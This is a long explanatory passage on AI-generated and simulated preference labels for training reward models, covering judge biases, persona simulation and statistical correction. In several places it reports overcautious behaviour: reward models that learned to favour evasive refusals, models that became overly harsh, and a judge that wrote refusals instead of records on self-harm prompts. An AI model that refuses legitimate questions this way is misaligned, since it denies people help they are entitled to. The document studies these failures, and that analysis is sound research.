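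When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained models gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than limits of 20% and 80%. With the tighter limits, the label on a pair of responses supports a reward gap of at most 0.41. This reduces the effect of a mistaken preference, but it also gives a response that 95% of raters would choose the same lead as one that 60% would choose.

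Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues then compared AI and human labels directly on three tasks. A large PaLM 2 model judged the pairs, and human evaluators assessed the trained models.

| Human evaluators' assessment | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
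| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons with the model trained on human labels, the model trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

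An even split means that evaluators liked the two models equally on average. That could happen if one model wrote better summaries of long posts and the other of short ones, so the models may still have learned different preferences from the two sets of labels. Adding AI labels to human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone. For summaries, Lee and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with people only on pairs where the annotator had a strong preference, which leaves out the near ties where a judge's bias can most easily decide the label.

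Judge-labelled data are now common. In introducing part of a textbook on RLHF, the publisher Manning notes that AI-generated data increasingly replace human annotation. One example is OLMo 3, an openly documented language model from late 2025. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists no human labels in its breakdown of the model's preference data, which contain 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 125,000 pairs in which a larger model's response was automatically preferred to a smaller one's, and 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations.

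The choice of labeller affected OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement. The rate more than doubled after preference training, and it was lower when the model trained only on the judged pairs than only on the automatic ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, also describes a length bias in the unfiltered preference data. Controlling for length made the model's answers much shorter but somewhat reduced its performance.

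### An imputation model fitted to other data

Unlike the imputation model in Rubin's procedure, a ready-made judge does not learn from the raters' own labels. Its verdicts reflect its pretraining text, the choices of another company's annotators, and its developer's decisions about how it should behave. Its errors therefore don't shrink when the raters supply more labels.

The worked examples in an AI judge's prompt can also shift its decisions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepts or rejects single items from two datasets of questions about videos. When a quarter or half of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human consensus. When the examples were skewed towards acceptance, the rate rose to 86.0% on one dataset and 83.0% on the other, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the consensus. An equal skew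 towards rejection had no such effect.

An AI judge can match the overall human rate and still disagree with people about individual items. Across that study's conditions, the judge's agreement with people had a kappa between 0.17 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.69.

Judges also differ in how they weigh the same qualities. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 language models on 50,013 pairs and found that two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time on average. On a subset of 11,524 pairs selected as subjective, that figure fell to 49.8%, although judges still agreed on 84.3% of questions about which response had more of some attribute. Seven people who judged 21 of these pairs agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. On such pairs, replacing one judge with another changes which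 qualities the reward model learns to reward, even if both judges read the responses correctly.

### Two judges with the same agreement rate

Suppose raters choose the more accurate of two responses 90% of the time and don't care about length. The more accurate response is the longer one in half the pairs. Two AI judges each agree with the raters' labels 80% of the time. The first judge disagrees at random. The second always agrees when the rater chose the longer response, but reverses the label 40% of the time when the rater chose the shorter one.

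| Source of the labels | Accurate response wins when longer | Accurate response wins when shorter | Reward gap for accuracy | Reward gap for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| Judge with random errors | 74% | 74% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Judge that favours length | 94% | 54% | 1.46 | 1.30 |

Random errors halve the reward for accuracy without creating any other preference. They are easy to undo, since a developer who knows that a fifth of the labels are reversed can recover the original 90% as (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60. The second judge adds a preference for length. Given two equally accurate responses, a reward model trained on its labels predicts that 79% of raters would choose the longer one, although the raters would split evenly.

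A high agreement rate can hide disagreements concentrated on one kind of pair. If 5% of the pairs concern immigration, a judge could contradict the raters on every one and still agree with 95% of all labels. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, had people label 300 randomly chosen pairs and took the agreement as evidence that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. If 5% of the pairs concerned immigration, that sample would contain only about 15 of them, too few to change the overall rate much. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that accuracy or correlation alone can obscure a judge's peculiarities. Of the four judges it compared, only the Skywork model had no length bias.

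### Length and position in real judges

GPT-4 made errors like the second judge's. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* found that, on Anthropic's human comparisons, GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer response and agreed much less with those who had chosen the shorter one. This bias, measured as the difference between the two agreement rates, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.40 for the second judge in the example.

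Those are old models, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that stronger judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several of them.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for the source of such errors inside open-weight models. One test used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse response looks better. Fifty judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, compared with a median of 89% on the easy part. Always choosing the shorter response would have scored 79.9%. The 45.6% figure is an average over both orders of the two responses. Before this averaging, agreement was 48.3%, because the judges' position bias partly masked their length bias.

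Some of these biases can be traced to specific parts of the network. Switching off a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Length bias corresponded to a single direction in the judges' internal activations. Removing that direction eliminated the bias but left the judges' agreement with people unchanged.

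The judges' activations still contained much of the missing information. A small classifier, trained on human labels to read those activations, reached 84.6% accuracy on the adversarial pairs. Its accuracy was 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, compared with 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. They also trained a small language model separately on three sets of labels. It ranked 46.3% of test pairs correctly when trained on a judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the classifier's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. This test had only 80 pairs, all built to mislead judges. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, the classifier did slightly worse than the verdicts averaged over both orders.

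### Preferring an answer and voting for it

In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues used website votes as their record of human preferences. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked each answer only against others to the same question, because popular questions attract more votes. They then had language models write answers aimed at four levels of engagement, and scored all the answers on logic, emotional appeal and expression.

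When aiming for higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, explicit logic was weakly associated with fewer votes, while emotional appeal and expression were more strongly associated with more votes. A predictor trained on the AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (correlation 0.947), but its ranking of real answers was almost uncorrelated with the actual one (−0.073). Four AI judges asked to rank the real answers did little better, with average correlations between −0.127 and 0.182.

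Votes also depend on who sees an answer and when, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as a sign of engagement rather than a direct measure of preference. They also asked 100 people to compare AI-written answers with matched real ones, to see whether AI answers would need to look human-written to close the gap with popular real ones. The annotators thought the AI answer looked more human 6.7% of the time, but said they would rather endorse it 60.4% of the time. A judge that favours explicit reasoning may therefore predict annotators' choices well and website users' votes badly. Whether its preference counts as manufactured depends on which group the developer named as the target.

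### Moral and political leanings

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models from six developers with a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models rated how wrong the acts in 116 short scenarios were, on a scale from 0 to 4. The scenarios came from an earlier survey and included a student copying answers and an employee joking with competitors about the company. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the human sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. For nearly every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human averages.

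Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they come from a small set of questions and a single human sample, and they can't show which stage of training caused the differences. The models also rated acts rather than responses. But an AI judge with the same leaning might give loyalty less weight than the public would when comparing two pieces of advice about reporting a colleague.

Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't remove a leaning they share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judges from different parts of the political range and tested them on three control responses. The left-leaning response scored 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5 instead of 0. The judges' scores agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.84 to 0.91. The test had only one balanced response and no human ratings of it, so some of the 15.5 may reflect the text rather than the judges.

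A judge can also match the majority's preference but get its strength wrong. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models match people's overall choices in the Moral Machine experiment, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare, but they make those choices almost every time, while people are divided. If 60% of people favour an option and the judge chooses it 99% of the time, the reward gap rises from 0.41 to 4.60. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) describes a suitable check, in which the model is asked about each dilemma once for every human judgment and its share of each answer is compared with the human share.

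### Values from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may have biases before it is trained on any preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The base language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

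Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It mostly disappeared only with about 100,000 pairs or more. Even with that many, a reward model built on Qwen differed from both. Two published reward models also differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved features of the base model.

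One-word replies are a narrow test and these reward models were small, but the results are what we would expect from a flexible model with limited data. If few training pairs involve a choice between freedom and friendship, the loss barely constrains that choice, and the model's preference depends on its starting weights. This can happen even if humans provide every label, in which case the preference comes from the base model and not from synthetic labels. But if an AI judge with the same preference provides the labels, they can reflect it too, and building the reward model on a different base would no longer remove it.

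### The case for replacing raters

Human labels have serious faults of their own. On MT-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Mukherjee and Sitaram used, people agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time. Human datasets can also be unrepresentative. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a collection of 1.75 million moral judgments that came mostly from educated crowdworkers in the US. The instructions given to raters can have unintended effects too. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response, which probably led them to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that".

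Manning's summary of the textbook's chapter on synthetic data gives the rule of thumb that human data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. The better source therefore depends on how many human labels are available. Suppose raters split evenly on some kind of pair, and a judge that labels unlimited pairs of that kind misestimates the split by 3 percentage points. Its expected squared error equals that of an estimate from about 280 human labels. If the judge is off by 20 points, its error equals that of an estimate from about six. For rare kinds of prompt with only a handful of human labels, a slightly biased judge may well be more accurate than those labels.

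An AI judge may also come closer to what raters would choose after careful thought, since it can read two long answers in full, while a hurried rater may skim them. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that human evaluators rated the model trained on AI labels harmless more often than the one trained on human labels. But because considered judgment can differ from quick judgment, a developer who claims to match it should test the judge against raters who had enough time and could look things up.

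Bai and colleagues also argue that using written principles makes training more open, because anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, while nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels by reading them. They acknowledge that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and suggest that a wider group of stakeholders should revise them.

### Authors, raters and the judge

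A published list of principles states its authors' values, which may differ from the raters'. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains its refusals, although their earlier raters had rewarded evasion. They told the crowdworkers who evaluated the new models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The favourable results therefore show that the models met the researchers' aim, but not that the crowdworkers would have preferred explanations without the instruction. The learned preference for explanations is manufactured relative to the earlier raters' choices, though the researchers stated it openly and had good reasons for it.

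Some learned preferences came from neither the raters nor the people who wrote the judge's principles. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. General words like "wise" and "polite" can be interpreted in many ways, and the people who wrote the principles may not discover how the judge applies them until they see the trained model.

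A developer can find the source of a preference by changing one thing at a time. If rewording a principle reverses the judge's labels on some kind of response pair, those labels depend on the wording. If the labels reverse when a different judge applies the same principles, they depend on the judge. Neither test shows what raters would choose. For that, the developer needs human labels on the same pairs, and can also use them to correct the judge's labels statistically.

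### Tracing a label to a rule

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) leaves the judge less to interpret. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters records the topic of a prompt and nine yes-or-no attributes of the prompt and response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict is preferred.

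In one case, a user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. One response discusses them and the other declines. The model records the topic as benign, so the rules classify the first response as helpful compliance and the second as an unjustified refusal. A reader who disagrees with the label can see whether to dispute the topic, the rule or the ranking. Lyu and Rahmani could recompute all 465 labels in their dataset from the stored records without rerunning the language model.

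They also gave the same Llama model the rules in plain language and asked it for verdicts directly. On the 443 pairs where its verdicts produced a winner, it agreed with the recorded derivations on 350 and reversed 93. Even with the same model and essentially the same rules, about one label in five changed when the model applied the rules itself. The rule-based system had selected the pairs, so the rate might differ on a random sample.

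A label that anyone can recompute may still be wrong. Six people annotated 200 prompts, and the model's errors were mostly in one direction. It recorded a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 cases where the human reference did not, and it never missed a request that the reference recorded. If a student asks why a past chemical attack failed, for a history essay, the rules treat an answer as helpful and a refusal as unjustified. But if the model wrongly records a request for steps, the rules treat the same answer as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, which reverses the label. Repeated over many prompts, this error would teach a reward model to favour refusing legitimate questions on sensitive topics.

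Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often such errors reversed a label, and nobody checked the final labels against human preferences. But a developer can use the records to find the labels that depended on that attribute, have people check the prompts for those labels, and then recompute the labels.

For eight of the 200 prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of a usable record. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful requests about self-harm. The model produced valid records for 96% of all prompts, but more than a third were missing in the group where a wrong preference could do the most damage. Human raters would have to label the missing pairs.

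## Simulating the answers of people who were not asked

An AI judge gives the same verdict regardless of who will use the finished model. Developers who want to serve people with different tastes need labels from each kind of user, and few can afford to recruit them all. Some therefore ask a language model to answer as a particular person would. They describe someone in the prompt, such as a retired nurse of 67 who goes to church every week, and ask which of two responses she would prefer. They may also include the person's earlier answers, and researchers call a simulation built on many of these a digital twin. The labels are safe if simulated answers split as real ones would within each group the system is meant to serve, not just overall.

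Argyle and colleagues popularised the approach in *Out of One, Many* (2023), which gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and compared its answers with theirs. But Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic answers varied too little and changed with the wording and timing of the prompt, as *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) recounts. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that synthetic samples can match human averages and still misstate how one answer relates to another.

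### Filling in half a survey

Survey researchers rarely need to invent whole respondents, but real respondents often skip questions. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk and colleagues tested whether language models can fill those gaps. For their main comparison, they used 140 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, on subjects from guns to gender. For each question, they drew 500 people who had answered it and deleted half the answers, either at random, according to the person's political ideology, or according to the answer itself. These correspond to Rubin's three mechanisms of missing data.

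Each method then filled the gaps, usually five times. Holtdirk and colleagues measured how strongly the opinion was related to ideology in the completed data and compared this with the figure for everyone who had answered the question. They also recorded coverage, which is how often the 95% confidence interval contained that figure.

The language models included gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba. A persona prompt gave the model only the person's background, including ideology. A fuller prompt added the 100 most similar respondents with their answers. The model generated a probability for each possible answer, and a program used those probabilities to draw an answer at random.

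The main classical method was predictive mean matching, which predicts a missing answer by regression and then copies the real answer of someone whose predicted answer is similar. MICE Forest uses decision trees, and TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on tables of data. Each cell below gives the median error in standardised units, then coverage.

| Method | Deleted at random | Deleted by ideology | Deleted by the answer itself |
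|---|---|---|---|
| Drop people with missing answers | 0.040, 96% | 0.046, 91% | 0.062, 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b, persona only | 0.045, 76% | 0.064, 65% | 0.049, 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 similar people | 0.035, 91% | 0.044, 88% | 0.048, 88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 similar people | 0.036, 84% | 0.061, 78% | 0.050, 85% |
| Predictive mean matching | 0.038, 96% | 0.047, 95% | 0.052, 88% |
| MICE Forest | 0.055, 80% | 0.049, 85% | 0.071, 73% |
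| TabPFN | 0.039, 94% | 0.041, 89% | 0.047, 86% |

With 100 similar people in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as predictive mean matching, but its intervals missed the true figure more often. It also took about 15 minutes per question on a data-centre chip, while predictive mean matching took a few seconds on a laptop. The persona prompt did worse than dropping the incomplete respondents in the first two columns but had a smaller error in the third. When people hide their views, the remaining answers are skewed. A model that never sees those answers can't learn the skew, so its outside knowledge has some value.

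Language models also failed more on some topics than on others. Coverage for predictive mean matching stayed at or above 86% in all 14 survey waves, whereas with 100 similar people it fell as low as 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen. The worst waves were about race in America and about gender and leadership. On a question about how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top business position, Qwen's intervals contained the true figure in 19% of 100 repetitions with randomly deleted answers, compared with 93% for predictive mean matching. Qwen reached 96% on a question about doctored videos, so a developer who tested only that question would miss its failure on the other.

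Most of these methods can understate uncertainty because they draw every round of answers from one fitted model. Only predictive mean matching drew new parameters for each round, as Rubin's procedure requires. When answers were deleted at random, its intervals had a median width of 0.232, almost the same as the 0.231 obtained from the 250 remaining answers alone. The intervals from gpt-oss-120b were 0.194 wide, roughly what 350 real answers would give. Outside knowledge might justify some of that extra precision, but their coverage of 91% suggests that the intervals are still too narrow.

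Narrow intervals were only part of the problem. In repeated tests of Qwen on the two questions above, the intervals were wide enough for the scatter of the estimates, but they missed the correct value because they were centred on the wrong one. More draws from the same model would not correct this.

### Accurate guesses and false differences

An imputer can predict individuals as accurately as possible and still distort the difference between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support some response, and nothing else about a person helps predict their view. The most accurate guess is that everyone in the first group supports it and everyone in the second opposes it. This is right 55% of the time, but it turns a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100. If support were 80% and 60%, the most accurate guess would be that everyone in both groups supports the response, and the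 gap would disappear. Drawing each answer at random with the group's true probability preserves the gap in both cases, but predicts individuals less accurately.

The survey experiments show the same trade-off. When TabPFN filled in the most likely answer instead of drawing from its probabilities, its median error for answers deleted based on ideology rose from 0.041 to 0.145, and coverage fell from 89% to 33%. In each of the first two columns of the table, MICE Forest scored best on a standard measure of predictive accuracy but did not have the best error or coverage.

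Holtdirk and colleagues gave every imputer the person's ideology, so their results don't show what happens when an imputer ignores the group that the analyst cares about. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of group A and 30% of group B favour a response. A developer collects labels from 30% of each group and imputes the other 70% from the overall rate of 50%. Support in the completed data is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56% for group A and 44% for group B. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 12, or 30% of its original size.

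The imputer assumes that the groups do not differ, so it is uncongenial with an analysis that compares them. Multiple imputation doesn't fix this. With 1,000 people in each group, Rubin's rules would give an interval of about 0.06 to 0.18, which excludes the true gap of 0.40. A developer who recorded which labels were imputed could discard them and recover the 0.40 gap from the human labels, but a pooled file without that record contains no sign of the error.

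Imputation distorts the results for a small group more than for a large one. If group A makes up 90% of the population, the overall rate of support is 66%, and imputation moves group A only from 70% to 67% but group B from 30% to 55%. In the completed data, most of group B appears to support a response that most of its members reject.

A model that is told the group can make the opposite mistake. Suppose it relies on a stereotype and predicts that 85% of group A and 15% of group B would support the response. The last column of the table shows the difference between the groups' log-odds, which is how far apart a reward model would place their preferences if it is given the user's group.

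| Labels | Group A | Group B | Gap | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 1.69 |
| 70% imputed, group ignored | 56% | 44% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 70% imputed from a stereotype | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0.61 | 2.84 |

Overall support is 50% in all three rows, so checking the average would reveal neither error. A chatbot personalised from the last row would give members of group B their group's majority answer more often than they want it, including to the 30% who prefer the other answer.

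### Simulated people and the people they represent

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared real Americans with their digital twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. Each twin's prompt contained that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, personas with only demographic details scored 0.746, an identical prompt for everybody scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The earlier answers helped to rank people relative to one another, but the correlation between simulated and real answers was still weak, rising from 0.15 with demographics to 0.20.

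The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which matters most for unusual opinions. Suppose real answers follow a normal distribution and the twins' standard deviation is 70% of the real one. About 6.7% of people would lie more than 1.5 real standard deviations above the average, but only 1.6% of twins would lie that far above it, so about three quarters of the strong views on that side would be missing from the simulated answers.

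The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. On average, their answers were closer to those of personas with only demographic details than to the real people's answers, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign of stereotyping. The twins were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented. A persona prompt therefore doesn't remove the leanings a language model shows as an AI judge.

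Adding detail to a persona may not make its simulated answers more accurate. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) simulated people's preferences between designs and found that personas with no features matched real answers about as closely as detailed ones did. The review *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reports that several studies found simulated answers too uniform, particularly for marginalised groups.

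Other results are more favourable. One team interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built agents from the transcripts. According to Peng and colleagues, the agents predicted answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers later. The interview team also reported a correlation much higher than 0.20, but calculated it across questions for each person. An agent can score well on that measure by agreeing with the statements most people agree with. Peng and colleagues instead measured whether the twins' answers distinguished people from one another on a single question.

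Simulations have recovered some group patterns too. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, a study of 67,201 people in 74 countries, language models matched individuals only modestly but reproduced most demographic differences. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), twins generally reproduced the pattern of trust in health care by gender and age, though their answers were too concentrated. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) let a twin answer only when its confidence exceeded 75%, and passed other questions to the person. The twin met that threshold on about half the questions, and its answers to those were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

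Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the comparison closest to preference labelling. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four language models and rank them. They then had GPT-4o simulate each participant from that person's demographics, a description of their values and their own statement of how AI should behave. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their rankings put the four models in the same overall order as the human rankings.

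Predictions of individual rankings were much less accurate. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time when it read that person's real conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations instead. Guessing would give 25%. People were not perfectly consistent either, but their ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it also ranked the first model in its prompt best 45% of the time and the last one best 7% of the time, while people showed only a slight position bias.

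The simulated users also chose different subjects from real people. They favoured debates about remote work and universal basic income, while only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. If a developer uses simulated users to write the prompts as well as the labels, the preference data may never include those subjects, and positivity would then fail on some of the questions that divide people most.

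### Training on simulated preferences

Several projects have trained on such data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats each user's reward as a weighted mixture of shared reward functions. In one experiment, GPT-4o role-played 1,500 real people from PRISM, the survey from which Kirk and colleagues recruited their participants, and produced about 110,000 preferences. The test preferences came from the same role-play, so a high score would show that the rewards capture GPT-4o's portrayal of these people. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o often picked the wrong favourite when portraying people. Their task was different, however, and the pairs in this experiment contained deliberately contrasting responses, which may be easier to judge.

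Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, generated more than a million preferences for invented people and used them to train a small Llama model to infer a new user's tastes from a few labelled pairs. One of the three datasets used 1,500 personas, each developed from an age, a place and a gender, and a language model predicted which response each persona would prefer.

A short description of a person often doesn't determine which option they would prefer. When it didn't, the program had a model pick a preference at random and add it to the description, so that later labels would agree with it. The average entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. If every pair were equally uncertain, this would be a change from a 66–34 split to about 97–3. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much.

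Both steps would be serious faults in a dataset meant to record what, say, older women in Asia prefer. The first turns uncertainty into a firm preference, and the second removes disagreement that may be real. But *FSPO* aims to teach the model how to learn a person's tastes from examples, which the real user supplies. For that purpose, invented tastes need only resemble real ones in variety and consistency.

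The test with people supports this to some extent. Fifty participants labelled some pairs, then compared personalised answers with the original model's and preferred the personalised ones 68% of the time. Simulated users preferred them 83% of the time, or 90% when the model first wrote a description of the user. The simulation therefore got the direction right but overestimated the benefit. The study left out questions of value and concentrated on matters such as travel, so it provides little evidence about religion or politics.

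Later researchers can mistake these labels for human ones. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied which people a developer should ask when a simulator supplies the remaining labels. The simulator's labels were worse for some personas than others. In the African collection, they scored 81.9% on average but 77.1% for the worst-served tenth of personas. Replacing a fifth of the labels with what the paper calls human ones gave 75% to 86% of the benefit of replacing them all. But the replacement labels came from the *FSPO* personas, so the experiment measures how well one simulation can be made to match another. Thirteen human raters did assess some of the trained models' answers, but they judged whether an answer suited a persona, not whether they liked it.

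### Whether a prediction counts as someone's view

Suppose a simulator did predict people's choices accurately. Would a system trained on the predictions have taken those people's views into account?

One argument for simulating these answers is that developers who lack labels from some group rarely stop to collect them. The reward model then applies everyone else's preferences to that group, as in the example where group B's view was reversed. A good prediction serves the group better than no data. The target preference is also defined as what a rater would choose, so an accurate prediction is enough to estimate it. Predictions can stay accurate for some time, too. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the statements they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences.

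Opponents can reply that expressing a view is an act, and that people who are asked can refuse, add a condition, or change their mind after reading the two responses. Someone who skips a question about abortion may not want a company to use their opinion, and an accurate prediction overrides that choice more effectively than an inaccurate one. When the same participants were given the chance to edit their old statements, 47% did, although most changes were small. They also rated the acceptability of methods that ask for preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer them from sources such as demographics or chat history. Those ratings were about personalising a user's own chatbot, and people might object more or less to a prediction that affects a model used by everyone.

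Ghafouri and colleagues point out that human labels don't always record a real preference either. But that doesn't justify simulated labels, because a twin will produce a label favouring one answer even when the person it represents has no preference.

The two sides defend different claims. Like an election forecast, a simulated label can be evidence of what a group would choose, but it is not a vote. A developer with 1,000 human respondents and 9,000 simulated ones may have a good estimate of what 10,000 people want, but has consulted only 1,000. The case for prediction also depends on accuracy, and current simulators are least reliable for individuals who differ from their group. These are often the people a system for varied users is supposed to include, and developers can only find out that a prediction about them was wrong by asking them.

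## Correcting synthetic labels with a sample of human judgments

Few developers can pay people to judge every pair, but most can pay for human judgments on some of the pairs an AI judge has labelled. Pairs with both labels form an audit sample. In the earlier length example, the developer pooled 1,000 human labels with 9,000 from the judge and created a preference for long answers. If the judge also labels the 1,000 pairs that people judged, the developer can measure its error on those pairs and correct for it in the other 9,000.

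### Subtracting the average error

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. Let $f$ be 1 if the judge picks the longer response and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ record the rater's choice in the same way. With $N$ unaudited pairs and $n$ audited ones, the estimated share of raters who prefer the longer response is

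$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (f_i - h_i).$$

In the example, the judge picks the longer response in 70% of pairs, both audited and unaudited. The raters pick it in 50% of the audited pairs, so the judge's average error is 20 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the judge's 70% on the unaudited pairs gives 50% and a reward gap of 0, compared with 68% and a gap of 0.75 from pooling.

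The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the audited pairs are a random sample. A bad judge costs precision instead. The variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-h)}{n},$$

so it depends mostly on how closely the judge follows the raters from pair to pair. The table gives standard errors for two judges that both pick the longer response 70% of the time. One chooses without any relation to the rater's choice. The other picks the longer response whenever the rater does, and in 40% of the remaining pairs.

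| Estimate | Judge unrelated to the rater | Judge that follows the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| PPI | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| PPI with the best weight (PPI++) | 0.016 | 0.012 |

With the unrelated judge, the developer would have done better discarding the 9,000 synthetic labels. This also happens with real data. In *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, Carlson and Dell (2025) estimated the share of newspaper articles that discuss rising geopolitical risk. The human labels alone gave intervals averaging 0.069 in width. Adding corrected labels from a keyword search widened them to 0.082, while adding corrected labels from a neural network narrowed them to 0.063.

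PPI++, a refinement from the inventors of PPI, avoids the loss by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_{\text{audited}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unaudited}} - \bar f_{\text{audited}}), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)\,(1+n/N)}.$$

With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with a weight of 1, it is ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI). The developer estimates the best weight from the audited pairs. The best weight is 0 for the unrelated judge and 0.64 for the judge that follows the rater.

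Even the better judge adds only modest precision. Adding its 9,000 labels to the human sample makes the estimate as precise as about 1,630 human labels alone would. No number of judge labels can make an estimate from $n$ human labels more precise than one from $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels, which here is 1,750, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's choices and the raters'.

A single average correction is not enough for a reward model. Suppose the judge picks the longer response 90% of the time for requests for advice and 50% of the time for factual questions, with equal numbers of each, while raters split evenly on both. The judge's average error is again 20 points. Subtracting 20 points everywhere leaves 70% for advice and 30% for factual questions, so the reward model learns to favor longer advice and shorter factual answers, although raters have neither preference.

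### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* by correcting the loss itself. Their main method builds on DPO, which uses the language model's own probabilities as the reward:

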